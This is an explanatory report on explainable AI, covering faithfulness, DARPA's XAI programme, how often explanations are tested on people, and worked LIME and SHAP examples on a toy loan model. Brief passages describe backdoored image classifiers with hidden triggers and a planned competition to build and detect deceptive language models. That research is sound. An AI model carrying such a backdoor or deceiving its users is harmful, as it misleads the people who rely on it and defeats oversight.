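# Explainable AI research and public databases of model explanations: what they have delivered

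## What is explainable AI meant to do?

Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field that tries to give people usable reasons for what a machine-learning model does. Such a model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. For instance, a bank supplies records of past borrowers, a training procedure finds patterns that separate those who repaid from those who did not, and the resulting model scores new applicants. Lenders, employers and hospitals now use these models in decisions about loans, job interviews and treatment, and the people affected often cannot tell how the model reached its result.

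People wanted AI systems to explain themselves long before the present technology existed. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, an account of a programme run by the US defence research agency, recall that early AI systems worked by logical inference and could provide a trace of their steps. Engineers built explanations from those traces, but users often found them of little help, because a summary of a system's inner workings does not by itself give a person a reason they can use. Later systems, which learn their models from data, do not provide even a trace of logical steps.

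### Why a trained model is hard to read

A learned model gets its rules from training, not from a programmer writing them, and training adjusts a set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples. A large neural network has billions of these numbers. An engineer can inspect every one, but a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise, such as income or reliability. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, also count random forests and XGBoost as black boxes. Both methods combine many decision trees, and a reader who could follow any one small tree could not follow the combination.

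Secrecy is a separate obstacle from complexity, because a lender may use a rule that anyone could understand and still keep it from applicants. Martens and colleagues point out that an applicant who learns what income would have been enough also learns the lender's threshold, which the lender may regard as its property. Better explanation methods help with complexity but not with a lender's unwillingness to disclose its rules.

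*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that explanations are needed for problems that nobody has fully specified. A lender may want its approvals to be fair but be unable to write down everything that fairness requires. A person who can see the model's reasons has some chance of noticing what the specification left out. The paper gives sorting mail by postal code as an example of a task that needs no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because long use has shown that the system works.

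### A loan model small enough to check

An invented loan model illustrates these ideas. It uses three yes-or-no facts from the lender's file: whether the applicant has a steady income, whether the file records arrears (missed payments), and whether she has a guarantor (someone who agrees to pay if she does not). The model approves an applicant if she has a steady income AND (no arrears OR a guarantor).

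| Steady income | Recorded arrears | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Approved |
| Yes | No | Yes | Approved |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Approved |
| **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** | **Refused** |
| No | No | No | Refused |
| No | No | Yes | Refused |
| No | Yes | No | Refused |
| No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

Three yes-or-no facts give eight combinations. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example treats all eight as equally likely, although they would not be among real applicants. The model then approves three applicants in eight. It refuses the applicant in the bold row, who has a steady income, recorded arrears and no guarantor, and she sees only the refusal.

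Real credit models are more complicated than this, but with a tiny one anybody can compare a proposed explanation with the actual rule, which users of a large model cannot do. The word "recorded" matters because the model's only information about the applicant is the file. If a clerk entered the arrears by mistake, the decision would follow the rule correctly but rest on a false record.

### What counts as an explanation

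An explanation here is information given to a person about why a model produced an output or how it behaves in general. Researchers have not agreed on a much more precise definition. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and say that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. Martens and colleagues call an explanation good when it fits the recipient's mental model, meaning their working picture of the system. On that view, a text that is a good explanation for an engineer can be useless to a borrower.

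People also ask different questions about AI systems. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe a bank of more than 50 user questions, drawn from interviews with 20 designers about 16 applications. Some users want to know why the model gave a particular result, while others want to know why it didn't give the one they expected, what would change the result, what data the model was trained on, or how often it is wrong. A refused borrower may have another question in mind. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The rule in the table answers the first question, but it doesn't establish whether people with arrears and no guarantor really do default more often. A model can also predict well from features that don't cause default.

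**Local and global.** A local explanation concerns one output, such as the refusal in the bold row. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs, such as the whole table for the loan model. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that someone who wants a justification for a specific decision needs a local explanation, while someone looking for bias needs a global one, since a single file does not show a pattern across applicants. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), on the regulation of AI in the public sector, notes that many policy texts provide for explainability without specifying whether the explanation should be local or global, or whether it should come before or after the decision.

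**Post-hoc and readable by design.** Some models, such as small decision trees, are simple enough that a reader can follow the steps to a decision without a separate explanation. A post-hoc explanation is made after training, for a model that was not built to be readable. It might score each input's contribution or restate the model as if-then rules. Most post-hoc techniques approximate the model, as Liao and Varshney explain, so they can leave out unusual cases or misdescribe what it computes.

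The usual objection to readable models is that they predict less well. Gunning and Aha describe this tension between performance and explainability. Liao and Varshney answer that it does not always hold, and that readable models can perform about as well as opaque ones when the data are well structured and the features are meaningful (as they often are in loan files). It is harder to say which models are readable. According to Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, researchers have no consistent definition or test of inherent explainability and often rely on intuition. A large regression model may fail the criterion they propose, even though it is only a weighted sum of its inputs, while a neural network with few connections may pass.

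**Faithful and plausible.** Suppose the lender tells the applicant that her employment history was too short. The explanation is believable but false, because the model has no such feature. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that researchers often confuse the two. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the reader acts on it with confidence. They hold models designed to be readable to the same standard. For example, researchers had treated attention, the weights a language model gives to different words of its input, as evidence of how the model reasons, until later studies cast doubt on this.

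Asking people whether an explanation seems right cannot establish that it is faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better task performance does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting was unrelated to how the system reached its answers.

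Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the inputs that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Each test rests on its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely devoted to the problem, reports that results can vary with the task and the model, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Part of the difficulty is that "faithfulness" has two senses. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps also match. If the lender's software evaluates the loan rule condition by condition, the eight-row table would reproduce every decision without describing the steps, so it would be faithful only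 in behaviour. That may be enough for an applicant, but an engineer who wants to predict how the model will behave after its parts are changed needs the steps.

### Who wants explanations, and for what

The loan model has at least four audiences. Its developer wants to find faults and improve it. The loan officer, a professional user, must decide whether to follow its recommendation. The applicant is affected by the decision. A regulator wants to know whether the lender treats applicants lawfully. Published lists are longer, and Liao and Varshney include the business owners who decide whether to adopt a system. They also caution that one person's needs change. For example, a doctor wants an overview of a risk-assessment tool when she starts using it, and the reasons for a particular score when she sees a patient.

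In practice, explainable AI serves developers first. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, draws on surveys and interviews with 59 people who build AI systems and have experience with transparency. These builders focused on accuracy and debugging rather than on helping end users and affected people understand decisions, and they had little confidence in the available explanation tools. The sample is small, and only 19 people completed the whole survey. But because the participants already work on transparency, builders in general are unlikely to be doing more to help people understand decisions.

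Explanations also reach readers they were not written for, because two kinds of public database now collect them. One kind holds explanations of models' internals, and the other holds the reasons companies give for individual decisions, such as an online platform's removal of a post.

### Three promises and how to test them

Most work in the field rests on three promises: that people will understand the model, trust it when trust is justified, and be able to contest its decisions. Gunning and Aha state the DARPA programme's aim as enabling users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The third promise comes more from law. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, trace the debate to Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In the cases it covers, Article 22 requires safeguards that include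 at least the right to human intervention and to contest the decision.

**Understanding.** People can be wrong about whether they understand a model, so a test has to ask them to use the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose two exercises. In forward simulation, participants receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. With the loan model, a participant who always answers "refused" is right in five cases out of eight, so participants have learned something from an explanation only if they do clearly better than that, and better than participants who saw no explanation. The most convincing evidence comes from real users doing their real task, but it is also the most expensive to collect.

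**Justified trust.** Explanations should help people trust good models more and bad models less. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) calls trust warranted when the model's actual trustworthiness causes it. The paper derives an experiment from this definition, in which researchers measure how much people trust a model, make the model worse or better, and measure trust again. If a loan officer trusts the model just as much after its predictions get worse, that trust came from something else, perhaps a well-designed screen. The paper adds that trust requires risk, so a questionnaire about a task with nothing at stake does not measure it.

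Trust is an attitude, and an officer may not act on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, therefore treats reliance separately, as behaviour. Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Counting how often people agree with the system doesn't show whether their reliance is appropriate. If a model gives the right advice on 90 files out of 100, an officer who always follows it is right 90 times but catches none of the ten errors. An explanation promotes appropriate reliance if officers who see it alongside the advice reject more of the ten bad recommendations than officers who see the advice alone, without rejecting more of the good ones.

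**Contestability** is the ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. It is easy to confuse with recourse, which means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision. Huang and Grote give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have won her an interview. She can use this to plan for next year, but she still doesn't know whether the rejection was a mistake. An experiment in which people find out how to get approved next time tests recourse, even if it is presented as a test of contestability.

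To test contestability, a researcher needs to know which decisions were wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) offers two standards. A loan refusal is normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid. It is epistemically incorrect if the real probability of repayment among people with her true features is above the minimum set by the lender's own risk policy. The lender has only an estimate of that probability and a file that may misstate her features, and an error in either can lead to a wrong refusal. The normative standard is hard to apply to refusals because an applicant who is refused a loan never gets the chance to repay it. Errors in the file are easier to establish, and an experimenter can introduce them deliberately.

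Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review of a decision from evidence strong enough to overturn it, and their own definition requires only the first. Studies may reach different conclusions about the same explanation depending on whether they count reviews or reversals. By either measure, people whom the model wrongly refused should succeed more often with the explanation than without it. An experiment to test this should also include correct refusals, because an explanation that merely prompted everyone to complain would not help reviewers find the mistakes.

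## What have the research programmes produced?

In August 2016 DARPA, the US defence research agency, invited proposals for a four-year programme to make machine-learning systems produce explanations for the people who use them. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), prioritised end users, meaning people who depend on a system's output, for example an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to investigate. Work began in May 2017 and ended in 2021. DARPA published its plans in advance, and the programme's managers later wrote an account of the results, so readers can compare the two.

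### What DARPA asked for

DARPA assumed that more accurate models tend to be harder to explain, with deep neural networks at one extreme and decision trees at the other. It therefore planned to fund a variety of methods and let later developers choose how much accuracy to give up for a clearer explanation. Gunning and Aha illustrate this trade-off with a graph they call notional, so the graph illustrates DARPA's assumption but is not evidence for it.

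The call outlined three ways to get an explanation. Researchers could modify a deep network or its training to make its internal features easier to describe, or train a second network to write explanations for the first. They could use models with a readable structure from the start, such as short lists of rules. Or they could leave the original model unchanged and fit a simpler model to its inputs and outputs, which DARPA called model induction. Anyone could do this with the loan model by submitting all eight combinations and looking for a rule that reproduces the answers. A large model has too many possible inputs for that, so the simpler model can only approximate it.

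DARPA also suggested using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. Such a story could easily be plausible but unfaithful to that reasoning, a combination Jacovi and Goldberg later warned against.

The programme had two kinds of test problem. In data analytics, a system searches images, video and text for events of interest, and an analyst decides which of its findings to report. In autonomy, a system learns to control something like a drone in a simulator, and an operator decides which missions to give it. The analyst needs explanations of why the system flagged a particular item, whereas the operator needs explanations that help predict what the drone will do in situations new to both of them.

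DARPA also wanted one team to summarise what psychologists knew about explanation and, ideally, to turn their theories into a computational model that could predict how effective an explanation would be. Designers could have used such a model to compare explanations without recruiting people to try each one.

### Eleven teams and one evaluator

DARPA chose eleven teams to build explainable systems. According to Gunning and Aha, five worked only on data analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. Daigle (2017), in *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project*, reported that one team, led by Charles River Analytics, had a four-year contract worth close to $8 million.

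The teams meant quite different things by an explanation. Charles River looked for where a network represented concepts that a user would recognise, then added and removed those concepts to see how the output changed. It used the results to build a causal model, which it turned into a short narrative for the user. It tried the method on pedestrian-detection software and a program that plays the Atari game Amidar. Raytheon BBN's team matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that a system could state that an object was a bicycle because it had both. Rutgers University's team explained decisions with examples, choosing the training cases that would best teach a user how the model behaved.

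For the first round of experiments, the evaluators asked for four conditions. Participants would use a system with its explanations, the same system without them, the same system with only some of them, and a leading conventional system that could not produce explanations. The evaluators needed the comparison with a conventional system because redesigning a model to produce explanations may have made it less accurate, so loan officers, for example, could make worse decisions overall even if the explanations helped them.

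The evaluators planned to measure how well an explanation met set criteria, how satisfied users were with it, how well users understood the system, how well they performed the task, and whether they knew when to trust the system. The evaluators had no separate category for faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation describes the model. The test of understanding came closest to measuring it, because it included predicting what the system would do in new situations, and an explanation that misdescribes the model should lead users to predict its behaviour badly.

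### What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. In Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*

According to the slides of the programme's second manager, 12,700 people took part in its experiments. Of these, 10,800 worked through an experiment on their own, for example on the paid-task website Amazon Mechanical Turk, and researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call. These are large numbers for a field in which studies often have no participants. But people doing paid tasks online usually have little at stake in the decision, which limits what such a study can show about trust.

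Turek lists several lessons. Users preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions over systems that gave only decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the system was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.

The last of these is the most encouraging, because appropriate reliance depends on catching wrong advice. The preference for explanations is much weaker evidence, since people may like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions. Turek gives no effect sizes, and the report he cites alongside the lessons dates from May 2019, when only the first of three major evaluations had taken place.

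One study came close to a forward-simulation test, in which people predict a model's output. Rutgers and GE Healthcare built a system that explained its diagnosis of a collapsed lung by showing similar images it had learned from. Radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. The examples may have taught them how the algorithm behaved, or the algorithm may have been easier to predict than the disease. Turek does not report a comparison with radiologists who saw no examples, which would help to separate these possibilities.

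In another project, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, let people advise a self-driving system through written rules. Turek reports that this raised users' trust well beyond what explanations alone achieved and also made the driving safer. The safety result matters because extra trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy.

Some of the programme's tools were more useful to engineers than to DARPA's intended end users. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built one for finding poisoned image classifiers, in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger that makes the model give a wrong answer. A person using the tool did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020. The researchers also found that people other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model, because they did not need the exact trigger.

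### Did explanations cost accuracy?

The programme produced some evidence against its own starting assumption. Berkeley's Guided Zoom technique checks which part of an image a classifier used for its decision and compares that with the evidence it relied on in training. If the two do not match, the technique can correct the prediction. Turek gives these results for a standard deep network:

| Images | Accuracy without Guided Zoom | Accuracy with Guided Zoom |
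|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

In their retrospective on the project, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) suggest a reason for such gains. Training a system to produce explanations gives it extra information about what to learn, which can help it form a better representation of the world. They add that this may not hold in every case.

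Adding an explanation technique to a deep network improved accuracy by between 1.4 and 2.7 percentage points, so explanation need not reduce accuracy. Someone choosing between a readable model and an opaque one would also want to know whether a small decision tree could classify the same images as well, which these gains do not show.

### What the programme handed over

| Planned | Delivered |
|---|---|
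| A range of explainable learning systems | Prototypes and techniques from eleven teams |
| A computational model of explanation | A literature review and descriptive models |
| Comparative tests on common problems | Separate user studies across many problems |
| A library of reusable software | The Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) |

The computational model was the clearest failure. Gunning and colleagues write that it proved "a bridge too far". The psychology team completed an extensive survey of earlier research, the *DARPA XAI Literature Review* (2019), and models that describe how an explanation works. In Gunning and Aha's version, an explanation changes the user's mental model of the system, which affects how well the user performs and when the user trusts the system. Researchers can use this version to decide what to measure, but not to predict which of two explanations will work better.

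The managers deliberately abandoned the common test problems because they thought they would learn more by trying many approaches in many settings. As a result, nobody could rank the eleven teams' methods, since results from a driving simulator are not comparable with results from medical images. The evaluators instead developed an "explanation scoring system", which, despite its name, scored the design of the user studies, including the choice of task and participants, the hypothesis and the analysis. A high score meant that the experiment was sound, even if the explanation it tested had failed.

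Gunning and colleagues conclude that there is no universal solution because different users need different explanations. They add that developers still lack well-established measures of whether an explanation works. They consider the programme a success mainly because it stimulated research, produced new techniques and showed how carefully researchers must design user studies. None of the four is independent of the programme, because two managed it, one led its evaluation and one supported it as a contractor. Even so, they give no overall estimate of how much explanations improved understanding or appropriate trust, although improving these was the programme's central aim.

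### What became of the toolkit

On its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* programme page, DARPA promised a library of machine-learning and interface modules that developers could refine for military or commercial use. The result, XAITK, combines a searchable repository of the teams' separate contributions with a more integrated software framework, and covers both data analytics and autonomy. The repository preserves code from finished projects, but developers who want to combine methods from several teams need software with a common structure.

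The software company Kitware has continued the work for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which wants tools for testing AI systems before the armed forces use them. The toolkit now focuses on computer vision and on saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected a model's output (Kitware, *CDAO JATIC*). In November, Kitware (2024) announced a further $2.2 million contract, which also pays for a second toolkit that tests how well vision models perform when conditions change.

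The saliency package, xaitk-saliency, is still available and has had regular releases. Its *Release Notes* cover versions 0.2.0 to 0.13.0, and the *xaitk-saliency* page in Anaconda's public software catalogue offers version 0.14.2. In February 2026, Depscope's automatically compiled *xaitk-saliency* entry listed 21 versions and one maintainer, and rated the package 20 out of 25 for maintenance and 0 out of 20 for popularity. The popularity score may miss use inside the Defense Department, for which Kitware is developing the tool, but it gives no sign of wide adoption elsewhere.

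DARPA therefore got software that lasted beyond the programme, but it is much narrower than the library DARPA promised. A saliency map for images would not help the loan officer or the refused applicant.

Companies have published open toolkits of their own, including Captum (for the PyTorch machine-learning library), IBM's AI Explainability 360 and Microsoft's InterpretML. But the builders whom Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky studied had little confidence in the available tools.

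### How often researchers test explanations on people

DARPA required its teams to run user studies, but most researchers in the field have no such requirement. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to find out how many of them test their explanations on people. With a professional librarian, they searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers with terms related to explainable AI in their titles or abstracts. They narrowed these to the 253 that also used phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", then read and scored them.

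Sixteen of the 253 papers were off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 reported testing an explanation method on people and 109 did not. Dividing 128 by the original 18,254 gives 0.7%, the figure on which the title is based.

That percentage is almost certainly too low. The authors did not check the other 18,001 papers for experiments, and their search terms did not include "user study" or "participants", two of the most natural terms for describing a test on users. They could have counted a paper as untested even if its abstract reported "a user study with 200 participants". The total also includes work in which scientists use explanations to make discoveries, which may not need a test on users.

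Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search had undercounted by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods on people. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five included an evaluation with users. That is almost thirty times their own rate of 0.7%. The survey covered a more selective group of papers, so the two figures need not agree, but the gap is too large for 0.7% to be a safe estimate for the whole field. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that most papers proposing explanation methods do not test them on people.

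The abstracts of the 109 papers used the language of human testing, but the papers included no human test of the method. Some papers claimed that their method was explainable by design and so needed no such test. Others compared the method's output with labels that people had supplied earlier, which shows whether the method agrees with those people but not whether anyone understands it.

The tests that did take place were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many used students to evaluate tools meant for doctors or pilots. Some researchers only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, but a loan officer could say yes and still approve every bad recommendation. Others had participants compare the output with an obviously worse alternative.

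### A new programme in 2026

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for another DARPA-led programme, this time on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. DARPA and the US National Science Foundation responded with AI Forge, developed with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They prepared it at a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies.

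In 2016, DARPA invited researchers to generate plausible stories about a system's reasoning. Its 2026 research agenda, *AI Forge*, warns that automated explanations could become "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much, and calls for continuous checks on the explanations. It also argues that many current methods show only that a feature mattered, while operators need to know which internal mechanism caused a decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress.

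DARPA now wants methods that let an operator find out why an AI agent took a whole sequence of actions. These agents set goals, make plans, use tools and update their memory. Another of DARPA's challenges is to trace the cause of failures that appear only after many steps, when investigators cannot see inside the model and have to work from its behaviour.

There is no public record yet of research funded by DARPA and NSF's AI Forge programme. DARPA's web page, *AI Forge*, reports nearly 130 responses to a request for information, which gathers ideas rather than grant applications. It says DARPA "will establish" the forum that is to select and fund university projects, and it lists no awards. *DARPA And NSF Quietly Stood Up A Joint Forum* (Almeida, 2026) noted that the agencies attached no dollar figure to the launch. Six days later, *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026),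 on the same grant-advice website, gave a range of $750,000 to $3 million for the projects. DARPA's page does not include that range, so it remains unconfirmed.

Private funders are also paying for interpretability research. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, plans to include a competition in its programme. Some teams will create language models that reason or communicate deceptively, and others will try to detect the deception without knowing in advance what behaviour to look for. This guards against a common weakness in demonstrations of explanation methods, where researchers already know the answer and can therefore recognise a convincing explanation.

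## How does feature attribution work?

Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to an output. For the refused loan applicant, it produces one number for her steady income, one for her recorded arrears and one for her lack of a guarantor. The saliency maps in DARPA's toolkit are one form of feature attribution.

The numbers are hard to assign because features act together. The loan model refuses this applicant because she has both arrears and no guarantor. She would have got the loan with only one of these problems, so it is unclear how much of the refusal to assign to each. An attribution method needs a rule for dividing joint effects. It also needs something to compare the applicant with, because a contribution is a difference between two outputs. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients differ in both the rule and the comparison they use.

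### LIME: a simple model around one input

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) imitates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier, since it only needs to submit inputs and read the outputs. It has four steps:

1. Describe the input as a list of parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
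2. Make many altered copies by deleting random words or greying out random patches, and run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, to the outputs. Errors on the copies closest to the original count most.

The coefficients of that sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for

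$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\; L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the original model and *g* is a candidate from *G*, a family of simple models. *L* measures how poorly *g* approximates *f*, using the closeness weights π, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so we can use all of them instead of a random sample. Each altered copy is the applicant's file with one or more of the three facts reversed. The table shows the best-fitting sums for three closeness rules.

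| Effect of each reversed fact on a copy's weight | Steady income | Arrears | No guarantor | Fitted score for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Cuts it to a half | +0.56 | −0.44 | −0.44 | 0.26 |
| Cuts it to a tenth | +0.17 | −0.83 | −0.83 | 0.02 |

The model's real output for her is 0, a refusal. When all eight files count equally, income dominates the explanation, because nobody without a steady income gets a loan. Income has little effect when only the nearest files count much, because either clearing her arrears or adding a guarantor would get her approved, while losing her steady income would leave her refused. All three rows describe the same model, so a LIME explanation depends on the size of the neighbourhood the user chooses.

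The fitted score is wrong in every row because no weighted sum can reproduce the AND and OR in the loan rule. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the altered copies and showing users the result. The choice of parts also matters. In their example, a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, and LIME cannot explain this by greying out patches because the tone covers the whole image.

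LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer who saw only the accuracy figure would probably have trusted the classifier.

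### SHAP: averaging over every order

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing joint winnings among the players in a group. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied the rule to models by treating the features as the players and the output as the winnings.

Imagine that someone reveals the applicant's facts one at a time, and that we work out the expected approval rate after each. The change that a fact makes depends on what we already know, so its contribution varies with the order. The Shapley value is the average of its contributions over all possible orders:

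$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* features, and *S* is a coalition, a set of features already revealed. The value *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when we know only those features. The term in square brackets is the change in expected output when feature *i* joins the coalition. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

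### The loan refusal worked in full

Each coalition's value is the model's approval rate among the rows of the loan table that match the revealed facts. This averages the model's output over the possible values of the absent features, treating them as equally likely.

| Facts revealed about the applicant | Matching rows | Approved | Coalition value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |
| Steady income | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
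| Arrears | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| No guarantor | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Steady income, arrears | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Steady income, no guarantor | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Arrears, no guarantor | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three facts can be revealed in six orders. Each entry in the next table is the change in the coalition value when a fact is added to those already revealed.

| Order of revealing | Steady income | Arrears | No guarantor |
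|---|---|---|---|
| Income, arrears, guarantor | +3/8 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| Income, guarantor, arrears | +3/8 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| Arrears, income, guarantor | +1/4 | −1/8 | −1/2 |
| Arrears, guarantor, income | 0 | −1/8 | −1/4 |
| Guarantor, income, arrears | +1/4 | −1/2 | −1/8 |
| Guarantor, arrears, income | 0 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **+5/24** | **−7/24** | **−7/24** |

The calculation starts from 3/8, the approval rate when we know nothing about the applicant. Averaged over the six orders, learning that she has a steady income raises the expected approval rate by 5/24, or about 21 percentage points. Learning about her arrears lowers it by 7/24, or about 29 points, and learning that she has no guarantor lowers it by the same amount. The three changes add up to −9/24, or −3/8, which takes the rate from 3/8 to her actual result of 0.

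Income contributes nothing in the two orders where it comes last, because her arrears and lack of a guarantor have already made a refusal certain. If the lender deleted the arrears from her file, the model would approve her outright. The −7/24 for arrears does not predict this change, because it is an average over states of partial knowledge.

### Why this average and not another

Shapley justified his formula by listing conditions that a fair division should meet. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, give four:

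- **Efficiency:** the contributions add up to the whole difference they are meant to explain.
- **Symmetry:** two features that have the same effect in every coalition get the same number.
- **Null player:** a feature that never changes the value of any coalition gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if one game is the sum of two others, a feature's number in it is the sum of its numbers in those two.

Shapley proved that only his formula satisfies all four. In the loan example, arrears and the missing guarantor get equal numbers because of symmetry.

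Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from three properties of explanations that add a base value and one number per feature. Local accuracy means that the explanation sums to the model's actual output. Missingness means that any feature absent from the input gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, the feature's number must not fall. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates the result that exactly one explanation has all three properties.

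*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) notes that the Saabas method, an earlier way to score features in tree models, is not consistent. An engineer could therefore make a model rely more on a feature and see the feature's score go down.

LIME's explanations are also sums of a base value and one number per feature, but its usual weights do not guarantee local accuracy. For example, it fitted a score of 0.26 for an applicant whose real score is 0. Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values, and called the result Kernel SHAP. These weights depend on the size of each coalition. With three features, the six partial coalitions get equal weight, while the empty and full coalitions get infinite weight, so the fit must match their values, 3/8 and 0, exactly. The regression again gives +5/24, −7/24 and −7/24.

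### How to treat an absent feature

The uniqueness proofs apply only after someone has chosen how to calculate *v*(*S*). Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so software has to put something in its place. Sarpong and Commey describe three ways to do this.

The marginal approach fills in missing features with values from a reference population, regardless of the revealed values. The conditional approach averages only over cases that share the revealed values. A single-reference approach takes the missing values from one fixed example, such as a typical approved applicant.

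The marginal and conditional approaches agree in the loan example because its three facts are independent, and all eight combinations are equally likely. In real files, the facts are related. Suppose people with arrears seldom have a steady income. Under the conditional approach, learning that the applicant has arrears would also lower our estimate of her income, so part of the effect of a probable lack of income would be attributed to the arrears. The marginal approach would leave our estimate of her income unchanged.

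Researchers disagree about whether the marginal or the conditional approach is better. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour the marginal approach because they think the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the marginal approach tests the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur in real data. The choice depends partly on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know which inputs the model uses has reason to prefer the marginal approach, while someone studying what a feature reveals about likely predictions in a real population has reason to prefer the conditional one.

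Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional averages but often assume independent features to simplify the calculation, so the software's results can differ from the definition when features are correlated. Using a single reference can change the result even more. If we compare the refused applicant with someone who has a steady income, no arrears and a guarantor, her income gets 0 because both applicants have a steady income, and her arrears and lack of a guarantor get −1/2 each.

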